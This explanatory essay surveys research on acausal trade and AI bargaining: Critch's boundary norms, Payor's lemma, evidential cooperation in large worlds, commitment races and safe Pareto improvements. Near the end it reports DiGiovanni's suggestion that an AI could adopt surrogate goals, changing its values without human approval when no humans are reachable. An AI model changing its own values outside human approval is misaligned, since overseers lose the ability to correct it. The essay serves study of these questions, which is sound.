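Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who has proved theorems about cooperation between programs, argues in *Acausal normalcy* (2023) that striking a deal with one particular distant mind is inefficient, even for an agent that could manage it. He recommends coalition reasoning, which means working out what a large and varied population of agents would broadly agree on. He expects the answer to be close to what people already call decent behaviour.

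### What is wrong with one-to-one deals

In the usual story, humans simulate an alien civilisation that is simulating humans, and the two reach an agreement through their simulations. Critch accepts that civilisations without contact could have something to offer each other. But to predict the aliens exactly, the humans' simulation has to include the aliens' simulation of humans, which has to include another simulation of the aliens, and so on without end. If the humans stop at some depth, the innermost simulated aliens have no simulated humans to respond to.

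One agent may be able to prove something about another agent's conclusion without running all of its thoughts, just as a mathematician can prove that the sum of any two even numbers is even without adding up every pair. Critch therefore thinks that reaching agreement through arguments takes much less computation than nested simulations. One reader replied that simulations can create a dependence between agents whose choices would otherwise be unrelated. An agent that gives up simulations can cooperate only with agents about which it can already prove something, or whose choices already correlate with its own.

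One-to-one deals also waste resources. Suppose the Protectors can spend one unit of resources on paperclips, which one civilisation in a million wants, or on something that one in ten wants. If every civilisation that gets what it wants is equally likely to reciprocate, the second option has 100,000 times as many potential partners. Critch advises producing what the "acausal economy" as a whole values, so that many civilisations have a reason to reciprocate.

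He adds that a civilisation has some say in what the whole population values or tolerates. It can support rules against harming bystanders and refuse to take part in certain kinds of trade, as countries do in an embargo. An embargo could make the Makers' threats unprofitable. The Makers gain 10 from each victim who complies and lose 2 by punishing each one who refuses. If 20% of victims comply, a policy of threatening gains the Makers 0.4 per victim. If enough victims join an embargo to bring compliance down to 10%, the Makers lose 0.8 per victim and would do better not to adopt the policy. A single refusal achieves almost nothing, so the embargo gives a victim a reason to refuse only if her choice correlates with the choices of many others.

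Critch had heard from a few people that thinking about acausal trade had damaged the mental health of people they knew. He blames presentations of the subject that focus too much on the worst possible trades. People looking for a business partner wouldn't start with whoever would treat them worst. Critch wants people to ask which arrangements are healthy or normal.

### Why he expects norms about consent

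Critch thinks moral philosophy, and to some extent theology, is the closest thing humans have to this kind of reasoning. A philosopher who asks whether everyone could endorse a rule is, very roughly, asking what beings who reflect on the same question would conclude.

Critch doesn't claim to know the full answer, but he expects norms about respecting boundaries to be common. A boundary, in his sense, is anything that roughly separates one region from another, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a computer firewall or a national border. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side, as in the norm "You should get my consent before entering my home." Critch thinks most people find a rule about copying each season's fashions shallower because it isn't about respecting boundaries.

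His main reason is that boundaries are easy to notice. Two people who have arranged to meet in a city but forgotten to name a place may both go to the main railway station, because each expects the other to think of it. Game theorists call such an option a Schelling point. A fence or a skin exists whatever anyone thinks about it, so an agent considering a norm about boundaries can expect many others to be considering the same one. Very different civilisations are unlikely to have the same fashions, but any living thing has to be separated from its surroundings somehow.

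Several of the norms Critch suggests bear on the dangers of acausal trade. One is that distant civilisations should get our consent before filling our surroundings with copies of themselves. Another is that anyone who can affect another agent's beliefs should give it true and helpful ones. If simulators generally followed that norm, they would not try to capture an AI's beliefs with copies. Critch also thinks the norms probably give civilisations time to work out what they endorse, since hardly anyone would want norms that were impossible to discover by the time they applied. That would ease the pressure to commit early. He thinks most existing species exist because they want to, so they would not have agreed to norms that required a species to let itself die out.

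These are conjectures, and Critch leaves most of the argument for consent norms to other work. He also doesn't expect everyone to follow the norms automatically. Humans often treat each other badly, and he strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey such norms. One commenter thought the norms could probably be worked out but would matter little while humanity was busy building AI. Critch agreed that people seem quite likely to destroy themselves with AI fairly soon.

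### Payor's lemma

The claim that arguments can replace nested simulations needs some support, because an argument could be circular too. If I will cooperate only once I am sure you will, and you will cooperate only once you are sure I will, neither of us seems able to start. To address this, Critch relies on a result in logic by James Payor, which Critch presented in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023).

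The result concerns agents that act on what they can prove. Let x be the statement "everyone in the group cooperates", and let □x mean "it is provable that x". Then □x → x means that if the group can prove it will cooperate, it will. Critch's *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* calls a group trustworthy if this condition holds. The condition might not hold, because a faulty verifier could prove false things and a group of people could misunderstand itself.

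Payor's lemma states that if a proof system proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x. In words, if a group will cooperate once it has proved that it is trustworthy, then it will cooperate. The proof has six lines.

| Line | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy. |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | If the group provably cooperates, it is provably trustworthy. |
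| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | If the group is provably trustworthy, it cooperates. |
| 4 | □x → x | The group is trustworthy. |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | The group is provably trustworthy. |
| 6 | x | The group cooperates. |

Line 1 is true by logic alone, because if x is true, then "if y, then x" is true for any y. Line 2 follows from line 1 by two standard rules. Whatever the system has proved is provable, and if an "if … then" statement and its first half are both provable, so is its second half. Line 3 is the assumption about how the group behaves. Line 4 follows from lines 2 and 3, because provable cooperation leads to provable trustworthiness, which leads to cooperation. The system has now proved line 4, so line 4 is provable, which is line 5. Line 5 meets the condition in line 3, so the group cooperates.

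Critch's theorem applies this to three agents, each with its own proof system. Each agent cooperates if it can prove that the group is trustworthy in this sense. If all three can prove it, they all cooperate, which gives the assumption in line 3. The rest of the proof shows that they do cooperate.

None of the agents has to simulate another agent simulating it. In the comments, Payor described his proof as looking at what the other agent is thinking, but assuming that whenever it checks whether you will cooperate, it finds that you will. This assumption ends the loop after one step. Earlier proofs of cooperation between programs used Löb's theorem, which says that if a system can prove □x → x, it can prove x. By Critch's count, a proof using that theorem takes about 18 lines. Another LessWrong user drew the two proofs as trees of imagined reasoning and found that Payor's went two levels deep,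 as when I imagine you imagining me, while the one based on Löb's theorem went four.

Agents of this kind are also hard to exploit. Suppose an agent cooperates only if it can prove that, if its own cooperation is provable, its partner will cooperate. A commenter showed that such an agent cooperates only when its partner provably cooperates. To cooperate with a partner that always defects, the agent would have to prove that its own cooperation is unprovable. A consistent proof system of this kind cannot prove that any statement is unprovable in it, so the agent defects.

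### What the lemma leaves open

The letter x can stand for any statement about what the group does. A group of extortionists could use the same six lines to agree on punishing everyone who refuses their demands, provided that verified trustworthiness about the punishment would lead its members to carry it out. Demski points out in *Comparing Payor & Löb* that Critch's strategy requires cooperation to be defined in advance. A commenter there argued that acting on □x → x is sensible only if x is good. If x is bad, it would be "harmful fatalism", in which an agent helps bring about an outcome merely because it expects it.

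The lemma therefore explains how agents could settle on a norm they are all considering, but not why they would consider that norm rather than another. The two AIs with different ideas of fairness could each verify a group that shared its own idea, but the lemma would not help them agree with each other. Critch has to rely on Schelling points to explain how agents would pick the same norm. His critics also ask who belongs to the population whose agreement counts, and whether its norms would protect those with little to offer.

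Civilisations also differ from the programs in the theorem, which reason about precise descriptions of one another. People reflecting on consent have no such description of the distant beings who might be doing the same. For them, the lemma shows only that reasoning about each other's reasoning need not go on for ever. It does not reduce their uncertainty about whether anyone else is taking part.

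Even for programs, the result is idealised. Payor notes in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* that the box allows proofs of any length, whereas real agents have limited time to reason about each other. *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019) had already extended Löb's theorem to systems with limited computing power. Demski is more concerned about uncertainty. Cooperation based on Löb's theorem can fail because of small differences in what the participants' proof systems can prove, and it doesn't carry over to agents that reason with probabilities. He thinks Payor's lemma looks more promising for such agents, but has not been able to turn it into a general procedure for making decisions.

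### Cooperating with a million agents

Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) introduced another form of coalition reasoning, now known as evidential cooperation in large worlds, which does not require proofs. It combines the reasoning behind the twin prisoner's dilemma with the claim that the universe contains very many agents.

Oesterheld begins with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must each reply C or D without consulting the others. Replying C gives each of the other 19 people $2, and replying D gives the sender $5. Everyone cares only about her own money, and the letter says that the organiser chose them because they think alike about such problems. Each person gets $38 if all reply C and $5 if all reply D. Someone who replied D while everyone else replied C would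 get $43, and whatever the others do, a person gets $5 more by replying D.

Oesterheld thinks the participants should reply C, because one person's C is evidence that the others will do the same. If replying C raises the probability that each of the others replies C by d, the expected gain is 19 × $2 × d, or $38d. Replying C gives up $5, so it is worthwhile when d is more than about 13 percentage points. With only one other participant, the gain could never be more than $2, so replying C would not be worthwhile even if that participant were an exact copy.

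Adding participants reduces the correlation required. In general, if N agents each become more likely by ε to help you by b when you pay c, cooperation is worthwhile when

Nεb > c.

Suppose there are 1,000,000 such agents, and your cooperation raises each one's probability of helping you by 0.00001, or a thousandth of a percentage point. You lose 5 units by cooperating and gain 1 unit from each agent that helps you. On average, ten more agents help you, so you gain 10 units and lose 5. You would break even with 500,000 agents. The Protectors needed a gap of 10 percentage points to make a single trade worthwhile, even though the favour was worth ten times the sacrifice it required. Here each favour is worth a fifth of your sacrifice, but with a million agents, a gap ten thousand times smaller is enough.

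The argument therefore needs a large universe. The physicists Vardanyan, Trotta and Silk calculated in 2011 that, with 99% probability, the whole universe is at least 251 times larger than the part we can observe. It may be infinite, and some theories add further universes. But agents count towards N only if they care about what happens in our part of the universe and their decisions correlate with ours. According to later work on the idea, they probably also have to take non-causal reasoning seriously. Someone who cooperates because of such reasoning has learned little about what agents who have never thought about it will do.

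In an invitation to comment on a draft of his paper, Oesterheld explained that an agent may have reason to help another that can never help it in return, because doing so makes it more likely that agents in a similar position elsewhere will help the first agent. The agents don't need to check on one another, just as someone playing against her copy doesn't need to see what the copy did.

### Agents who share your values

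The threshold leaves out one kind of loss. Someone who wants to reduce suffering everywhere also cares what others with the same goal do. If she diverts resources to other people's values, those who share her goal and reasoning probably will too, and she will count their sacrifices as losses.

In the example, suppose that 100,000 of the agents elsewhere share her values and that her cooperation raises each one's probability of cooperating by 0.00002. On average, two more of them then cooperate, and each gives up 5 units. Counting her own sacrifice, her values lose 15 units and gain only 10 from the agents with different values, so she should not cooperate.

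Much depends on how strongly an agent's decision correlates with those of agents who have different values. Some people think the correlation falls so quickly that it is very weak for anyone except a near-copy, or even for a copy in a different mood. Others think two agents' decisions correlate enough if both accept the same decision theory and face the same abstract choice. In one toy model from later work, an agent's choice has twice as much bearing on the choices of agents who share its values as on those of agents who don't, but a favour gives the recipient three times what the giver loses. Cooperating is then about one and a half times as good as not cooperating. Nobody has measured either ratio, and if the first were four to one, cooperating would be worse than not cooperating.

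A negative correlation would be even worse, because your cooperation would make others less likely to cooperate. Advocates consider this unlikely, since an agent would have to reason much as you do and then systematically do the opposite.

Multiplying by N also doesn't help if ε is exactly zero. People who deny that human choices depend on distant minds will reject both this argument and acausal extortion. Someone who accepts a small but real correlation may have to take both seriously. But extortion requires the threatener to make its victims' choices depend on its policy, while in Oesterheld's argument the correlation comes from the agents already being similar.

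### A compromise between values

To benefit agents with different values, you have to decide how much weight to give each agent's values. Decision theorists represent an agent's values with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. Oesterheld argues that all the cooperating agents should maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions, with weights chosen so that each agent gains equally from the compromise.

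He imagines someone who cares only about suffering and lives where hardly any is left. She can reduce it a little further, which is worth 1 unit to her, or create a flourishing society with art and science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere. Another agent cares about art and already has plenty of it, but lives in a world full of wars and suffering she could easily relieve. They gain very little if each pursues only her own values, but if both maximise the sum of their values, each does what the other cares about and receives far more than she gives up.

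The agents get the full benefit only if they all use the same sum of everyone's gains and losses. Suppose each agent can do favours that lose her 1 and gain someone else 10. If everyone counts her own losses 20 times as heavily as other people's gains, nobody does any favours, and each agent misses a net gain of 9 from each exchange of favours.

A compromise can also include projects that serve several values. Suppose one agent values only athletic achievement, another values only friendship, and each can spend a dollar to produce 1 unit of what she values. If a dollar spent on people who win a team sport with their closest friends produces 0.75 units of each value, each agent gets 1.5 units if both spend their dollar that way. No such project exists for an agent who wants as many paperclips as possible and one who wants as few as possible. With equal weights, their wishes cancel out, so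 the compromise favours things that many agents want and few oppose.

Maximising the sum of both groups' payoffs also makes threats pointless. When the Makers punish the Protectors, the Protectors lose 20 and the Makers lose 2, so the sum falls by 22. An agent maximising the sum would never carry out the punishment. The Protectors might still make paperclips, because they would lose 1 and the Makers would gain 10, but they would have the same reason to do so without a threat.

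Choosing the weights is harder. Oesterheld admits that comparing how much different agents gain is difficult. Johannes Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) draws on bargaining theory, including the Nash solution, but people disagree about which bargaining solution is fair.

Commenting on *Acausal normalcy*, Wei Dai asked why distant civilisations would settle on norms about boundaries when they could each work out their values and merge their utility functions into one. Critch replied that merging makes an agent vulnerable, so agents need some way of deciding whether, how and how far to merge. He asked what would happen if one party had changed itself into a "utility monster", with enormously exaggerated preferences, to exploit the procedure.

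Suppose two agents are dividing ten units and one of them alters itself to value each unit a thousand times as much. Maximizing the sum of their gains would then give that agent everything. The Nash solution, which maximizes the product of their gains, still gives each agent five. Critch thinks this shows that questions about boundaries come before questions about combining values. Oesterheld's weights could also guard against exaggeration if the agents had a sound way of comparing gains, which he admits is difficult.

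Someone might still worry that acausal cooperation would benefit agents whose goals she detests. Later work argues that she would gain nothing by staying out for that reason. Agents with opposite goals would see the same cooperation as good for them, so her refusal is no evidence that they will refuse. They would continue to cooperate, and she would lose her share of the benefit.

In practice, nobody knows what most distant agents value. Oesterheld thinks that evolution and the history of human cultures provide at least weak evidence of their values. He recommends promoting cooperation on Earth, moral pluralism and moral reflection. He also wants to ensure that our descendants take part, since they will be better placed to work out what distant agents value. He thinks it may be most important to ensure that future superintelligent AIs reason correctly about decision theory. The Center on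 Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of the field lists several later papers, some about AI, but says that the subject is not currently one of the center's research priorities.

### Nesov's contracts

In a LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging, proposed that large agents could coordinate through small "contracts" without picturing any particular counterparty. By a contract he means a computation that several agents each allow some influence over what they do. Laws, social norms and moral principles work similarly, because each guides a narrow part of many people's behaviour.

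The agents don't have to understand one another, because the contract is the same computation wherever it runs, like a sum on two calculators. A vast and incomprehensible mind may decide whether to follow a contract, but it can't change its terms. Agents with no contact would have to find contracts simple enough for others to think of too. Nesov expected them to follow a mixture of many contracts.

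Agents following a contract still have to consider who else might be following it, but only as a class. Suppose 1,001 agents could each pay 5 to give every other agent 0.01. Each gains only if more than 500 of the others pay. A contract could direct its followers to estimate how many others are following it, and to pay if the number is more than 500. They don't need to know what any of the others is like. An agent deciding separately would prefer to keep its 5 and still receive what the others gave. Followers of the contract can't do this, because a single calculation determines what they all do.

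Nesov's questioner kept asking how anyone could know that a "giant messy agent" would follow the contract instead of laughing at those who wasted resources on it. In his example, Omega, in a region nobody can reach, will donate $1,000,000 to charity if you burn $1,000, and only $1,000 if you don't. Nesov answered that knowing those facts is enough reason to burn the money. In more realistic cases, he said, your part is to follow the contract, and the contract has to account for how many others are following it. The questioner found this too abstract and was not persuaded.

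His question still needs an answer. A contract's content is the same whoever runs it, but whether a distant agent gives it any influence depends on that agent. If the contract relies on too high an estimate of how many agents follow it, all its followers lose. Nesov's proposal removes the need to understand any single mind, but it still requires the same kind of estimate as Oesterheld's N.

### Which kinds of lock-in this would reduce

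Coalition reasoning would do most to reduce lock-in by fixation, in which a person comes to feel bound by dwelling on one imagined agent. She instead considers how many agents would want something, so she has no single face or voice to dwell on. She can do this without settling any dispute about decision theory, since it changes only what she thinks about.

Reasoning about many agents at once would also weaken lock-in by theory. An agent that accepts non-causal reasoning would no longer have to obey whichever mind it happens to imagine. It would consider every agent whose choices correlate with its own, including that mind's rivals, who want the opposite, and other victims, whose refusals correlate with its own. A demand made by only one mind would carry little weight among all these agents. The agent would still be bound by the compromise among them, which may require real sacrifices.

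Reasoning about many agents at once could raise or lower the risk of lock-in by precommitment. If Critch is right that the norms allow time for reflection, an agent has less reason to commit quickly. But Nesov thinks an agent should decide how much influence to give a contract before it knows what the contract will conclude, and deciding this in advance is itself a precommitment.

Captured belief would remain a problem even if an AI reasoned about many agents at once. An AI that thinks it is probably in a simulation can stop imagining a particular simulator and still believe that some simulator controls what happens to it. Considering many possible simulators might show that their wishes cancel out, but it would not make the AI any more confident that it is on Earth.

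## Whether thinking longer makes an agent safer or more exposed

Critch expects distant civilisations to give one another time to reflect, whereas Kokotajlo expects agents to commit early because they fear what they might learn. That fear needs explaining, because more knowledge can only help in most decisions.

### Why information is normally safe

Suppose a traveller must cross a river. An old bridge has an 80% chance of holding. She gains 10 if she crosses it safely and loses 50 if it collapses, while a long detour gains her 2. Crossing the bridge has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so she takes the detour. If she can inspect the bridge for free, she crosses when it is sound and takes the detour when it isn't, which has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4.

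A useless inspection would do no harm, because she could ignore it and take the detour anyway. Whatever she finds, she can still make her original choice, so free information never lowers the expected value of the best choice for a lone causal reasoner who draws the right conclusions from evidence.

This result assumes that the bridge's condition doesn't depend on whether she inspects it or on what she would do with the findings. Another agent's behaviour might depend on such things. In Chicken, if a driver is known to look before choosing, the other driver has a reason to go straight, because the first will see this and swerve.

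Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) gives a version of counterfactual mugging in which the trillionth digit of pi replaces the coin and the prize is $1,000. Before you know the digit, a policy of paying the $100 is worth $450. If you calculate the digit first and find that you'll be asked to pay, you keep your $100. But the predictor can foresee that you would refuse, so the policy of calculating first and acting on the answer is worth nothing.

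Knowing the digit causes a loss only if you act on it. If you knew you would need it only for a quiz show, you could use it there and ignore it when the predictor called. But an agent usually can't foresee where knowledge will help her and where others will exploit its effect on her.

### Paying not to know

An evidential reasoner may even pay to stay ignorant. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) discuss a version of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will reveal the contents of the closed box unless the agent gives them $1. The predictor has foreseen both whether she will pay and which boxes she will take. An evidential agent knows that if she sees the contents, she will take both boxes whatever the closed one contains. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, she can expect $11,000 by looking. If she pays to stay ignorant, she will take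 only the closed box and can expect $989,999, so she pays.

Isaacs and Levinstein don't consider this very damaging to evidential decision theory. The agent foresees that her later self will choose badly by her present standards, and staying ignorant is her only way to prevent that. If she could bind herself to take one box, she would save the dollar. An updateless agent wouldn't need to pay, because it would take one box even after seeing the money.

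Their own example is harder to excuse. Captors toss a coin and will free their prisoner, John, if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, they show him a light that is red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads, and is otherwise green. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make the light red in any later round, however the coin landed. The captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain he would make the same choice each time.

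Paying doesn't affect the coin, but it changes how strongly a red light indicates torture. Suppose 1,000 prisoners' coins landed tails and another 1,000 prisoners' coins landed heads. If none of them pay, the tails group sees 1,800 red lights and the heads group sees 200, so a prisoner who sees a red light has a 90% chance of torture. If they all pay whenever they can, each group sees 90 more red lights. The totals become 1,890 and 290, and the chance falls to 86.7%. The captors torture the 1,000 tails prisoners either way, but an evidential agent pays the dollar because of the lower chance, while causal and functional agents keep it.

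Some philosophers would object to how this calculation treats John's uncertainty about which round he is in. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid the objection by making the light bright in one round and dim in the other, and they get the 86.7% from that version.

An evidential agent might avoid finding out about a distant threatener just because ignorance looks like better news. This would protect the agent only if the threatener's policy depended on what the agent knew. Evidential reasoning alone therefore can't justify the advice not to think about distant minds.

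### Whether updatelessness removes the problem

An updateless agent would follow the $450 policy even after calculating the digit. Some people conclude that superintelligences will be updateless and so avoid the problems of commitment races. Soto thinks this leaves the problem unsolved, because the agent still has to decide which information its actions should depend on. In Chicken, for example, whether it should respond to the other driver's choice depends on which opponents are likely, and it has to judge that from its initial beliefs.

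Even if the agent learns everything first and decides afterwards what to use, others can exploit it as before when that decision depends on what it has learned. If the decision doesn't depend on that, the agent is still relying on its starting beliefs.

Yudkowsky commented on the post that its description of an agent afraid of information didn't match his understanding of updatelessness. In his view, an updateless agent responds to each discovery as its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant. Learning could harm it only if some perverse agent punished it for having learned, and that agent would lose by doing so.

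Soto agreed that an updateless agent can read whatever it likes, and said he had called it scared only as an illustration. His concern was whether its actions should depend on what it reads, and he argued that no rule gives the right answer for every set of starting beliefs. Agents with different beliefs may choose policies that clash, as the two AIs with different ideas of fairness did.

According to Soto, Yudkowsky also expects superintelligences to be clever enough to avoid outcomes that are worse for everyone. Soto replies that intelligence helps most with tasks whose difficulty stays fixed. As an AI gets better at Go, beating a human becomes easier, but beating a copy of itself does not. Smarter agents will find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get slightly more than their share. The improvement in cooperation might be greater, but Soto has seen no convincing argument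 that it will be.

Soto also questions whether strongly updateless agents would survive for long. An agent that stakes everything on its starting beliefs resembles a gambler who bets all her money whenever the odds favour her. She usually goes broke, and her average winnings are high only because of a few huge successes. An agent that adjusts to its opponents loses some bargaining power but avoids the worst fights, though it might lose most of its resources to bullies. He thinks it unlikely that most superintelligences will settle on the same high degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily.

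Other readers thought better-designed agents could avoid the race. One suggested that an agent should update on what it works out by thinking but remain updateless about what it observes, so that it would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. Such an agent would lose money in the pi example, but the commenter doubted that such cases were common. Soto replied that equivalent situations might arise often in bargaining, and that other agents might not give up the advantage of committing before they had thought.

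Another commenter argued that an agent should be free to learn about an opponent's commitment without always giving in to it. Two drivers could first try to agree to toss a coin for who goes straight, which is worth 0 to each on the payoffs in the earlier Chicken table. If one has instead committed himself to going straight, the other should sometimes go straight too, so that he does worse than he would have with the coin toss. If she does so 10% of the time, he averages −0.1. She averages −1.9, compared with −1 if she always yielded.

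This policy deters only opponents who foresee it, and it works smoothly only if both drivers have the same idea of a fair arrangement. Soto pointed out that the other driver might adopt a policy of punishing anyone whose idea of fairness is too far from his own. Yudkowsky's correction shows that an updateless agent doesn't need to avoid knowledge, but agents with different starting beliefs may still choose incompatible policies.

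People have less to fear from learning. If the sceptics are right that no distant agent's policy depends on how a particular person would respond, she is in the same situation as the traveller at the bridge, and thinking longer can't weaken her bargaining position.

### Whether there is any hurry

The LessWrong post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI means artificial superintelligence) accepts that agents should commit before learning what others have committed to, but denies that they have to hurry. It recognises only two deadlines. An agent must commit before it simulates the other side and reads its commitment, and before its own reasoning becomes too complex for the other side to simulate. The agent chooses when to run its simulation, and the second deadline is remote because the other side may have a computer the size of a galaxy. The agent can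 therefore think carefully about what to demand before either deadline.

In many thought experiments, an agent wins by being as simple and immovable as a rock. The author thinks such agents would have no power in reality unless something more intelligent had made them, in which case the bargain would be with their maker.

Even with plenty of time, two agents that can't see each other's demands might together demand more than there is. One proposal is to use penalties that grow with the size of the clash. Suppose each agent commits to taking 51% of a pie and to destroying anything the other takes beyond 49%, plus another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each penalty increases the other agent's shortfall, which increases the penalty that agent imposes in return, until both are left with 47%.

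The demands exceeded the pie by 2%, which destroyed 6% of it. Under these rules the loss is always three times the excess, so two demands of 60% would destroy 60% of the pie, and two demands of two-thirds would destroy all of it. The extra half-point penalty is meant to discourage greed. Without it, a side could demand 70% in the hope that the other would give in, and still keep 49% if it didn't. The author expects superintelligences to guess each other's demands well enough to avoid large losses.

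On 13 April 2025 the author acknowledged that an agent might accidentally imagine its opponent accurately while deciding what to commit to, and put the plan's chance of working at 75%. Three days later they described a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment, promising to yield to any opponent that had bound itself before realising that anyone might make this exception. The exception appears to have no downside, because it doesn't encourage an opponent that knows about it. But if agents add it, an opponent that commits in ignorance wins again, and the race may return. The author still thought the penalties could stop a small clash from becoming a disaster.

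A commenter offered another reason to expect fair outcomes. Refusing an unfair offer from a rock punishes whoever decided to become one. If greedy negotiators often turned themselves into rocks, others would learn to refuse rocks' demands, and the trick would stop working. The author came to think this might be the better explanation. It requires a complex agent's refusals to influence much simpler minds, which seemed impossible at first. But a complex mind might decide using simple reasoning that a simpler mind could follow.

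### Commitments that allow for second thoughts

An agent that commits early could still leave itself room to correct a mistake. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) considers agents that commit before an important possibility has occurred to them. A closed-minded agent keeps to its policy when it becomes aware of the possibility. An open-minded agent works out what probability it should have assigned to the possibility at the start, then switches to the policy that would have been best given that probability. It doesn't abandon its policy merely because a risk it had already allowed for turned out badly.

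In their example, a driver in Chicken faces an opponent who chooses first but can predict her perfectly. If she will go straight whatever he does, he yields and she gets 0. If she would yield to him, he goes straight and she loses 1. She therefore commits to going straight. To her surprise, he goes straight too, and she realizes that some opponents are crazy and go straight regardless of what they predict. She would lose 10 in a crash, so she should yield if the probability she should have assigned to crazy opponents is above 10%.

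Suppose that probability is 20%. Always going straight would lose her 2 on average, and yielding loses her 1, so she yields. But a sane opponent can foresee this and go straight to make her think of crazy opponents. She then loses 1 to someone who would have yielded to a closed-minded driver.

Macé and colleagues also define an agent that refuses to revise its policy whenever doing so would let others exploit it in this way. They prefer the agent that can be exploited, because it does better on average, judged by its improved beliefs. In the LessWrong discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, they answered an objection that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. They replied that the agent gives up no expected value if it judges by the beliefs it should have had at the start.

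It isn't clear how an agent should choose those beliefs. One popular rule keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged when a new one comes to mind, but some philosophers object that discovering the new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. An open-minded agent might also decide to become closed-minded, for instance because others could predict a fixed policy more easily and would take the agent's commitments more seriously. Open-mindedness may help agents choose safer commitments, but Soto doesn't think it removes the conflict between learning and bargaining power.

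A compulsory delay would give agents time to notice that their commitments clash before they become binding. The boomerang protocol requires agents to register commitments in a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body. Each commitment is provisional for a fixed period, during which its maker submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw it. An agent that registered later can make its decision depend on the earlier agent's, but not the other way round.

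Suppose two drivers throw out their steering wheels a second apart, neither seeing the other do it. Each would lose 100 in a crash, lose 20 by swerving alone, or gain 10 by making the other swerve. The protocol gives both a chance to take the wheel back. The second driver can submit a decision to withdraw if the first does not, so he loses 20 instead of 100. A further rule lets them bargain. If the first driver agrees to stop too, he might offer to stop, admit that she is braver and pay her 1. She then gets 11 instead of 10, and he loses 1 instead of 20.

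The decisions have to stay sealed until the deadline because if drivers could prove early that they would keep their commitments, they would start a new race to do so. To prevent this, anyone who learns a decision early can cancel the commitment. The protocol still favours whoever registers first, and agents could evade it by making commitments elsewhere. AIs on Earth might be able to agree on such a system, but it wouldn't help with acausal bargaining, because agents with no contact have no shared register or clock.

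### Replacing the fight

Safe Pareto improvements reduce the harm done when bargaining fails. A change is a Pareto improvement if it benefits someone and leaves nobody worse off. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2022) called such a change safe if this holds whatever bargaining strategies the agents started with. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026), Anthony DiGiovanni gives the example of two AIs that agree to simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting one.

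Suppose two AIs are dividing 16 units of a resource. If talks fail, neither gets any of it, and they fight, so each loses 10 units. They could agree that instead of fighting, each will destroy 1 unit of its own property. One AI is deciding whether to demand 8 units, which it expects the other to accept 80% of the time, or 11, which it expects the other to accept 65% of the time. The table shows its average payoff.

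| Demand | If failure means a fight | If failure means the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 8 units | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| 11 units | 3.65 | 6.8 |

If the AI continues to demand 8, it gains 1.8 on average from the substitute, because it loses 9 less in the 20% of cases where talks fail. But the smaller loss also makes demanding 11 more attractive. If both AIs demanded 11, they would be asking for 22 units out of 16, so talks would always fail and each would lose 1. That is worse than the 4.4 each expected to gain when failed talks led to a fight. The agreement is therefore safe only if both AIs continue to bargain as though they would lose 10 if talks failed.

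The AIs can benefit without agreeing about fairness. The pair committed to the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions would still fail to reach a deal, but they would no longer have to fight a real war over it.

One of the AIs might still refuse the substitute because it suspects that the other would accept and then raise its demand. It could protect itself by accepting only if the other demands the same amount as it would have if the first AI had not taken part. A stricter test is whether the other demands the same amount as it would have if it had known in advance that the first AI would refuse. For example, an AI that demands 60% whether or not its counterpart takes part passes the first test, but it fails the stricter one if it would have demanded only 50% had it known that its counterpart would refuse. DiGiovanni says it is still unclear whether the stricter test is necessary.

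The AI might also worry about opponents that refuse the substitute but demand more from anyone willing to use it. Or the two AIs might recreate the dispute they were trying to avoid by insisting on different substitutes, for example because each wants the one that favours it.

In 2024 DiGiovanni and colleagues gave conditions under which each agent would prefer to use the same safe Pareto improvement. Under these conditions, the agents commit at the same time, can verify what each would have demanded in other circumstances, and don't expect that accepting the improvement will make opponents who refuse it bargain harder. The 2026 agenda aims to relax these conditions or find out how much depends on them. Verification would be especially hard for agents with no contact, and a human can't verify what an imagined superintelligence would have demanded.

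Another kind of safe Pareto improvement gives an agent a surrogate goal, something harmless to care about that draws threats away from what matters. The Protectors could build a successor that hates the destruction of a certain pile of sand slightly more than what the Makers threaten to do. The Makers would then do better to threaten the sand, and if they followed through, they would destroy only sand. The successor would have to give in exactly as often as the Protectors would have, because giving in more often would make it easier to exploit and giving in less often would lead to more punishments.

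DiGiovanni says surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. He expects AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but fears that hasty decisions could prevent this. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests letting the AI adopt surrogate goals without approval when it cannot reach any humans.

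### Early agreements between people

People making ordinary agreements also have to choose between committing early and learning more. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers deals that people or governments might make before artificial general intelligence (AGI) transforms the world. Some deals are possible only while the parties are uncertain. A homeowner and an insurer can both benefit from signing a policy before lightning strikes the house, but not afterwards.

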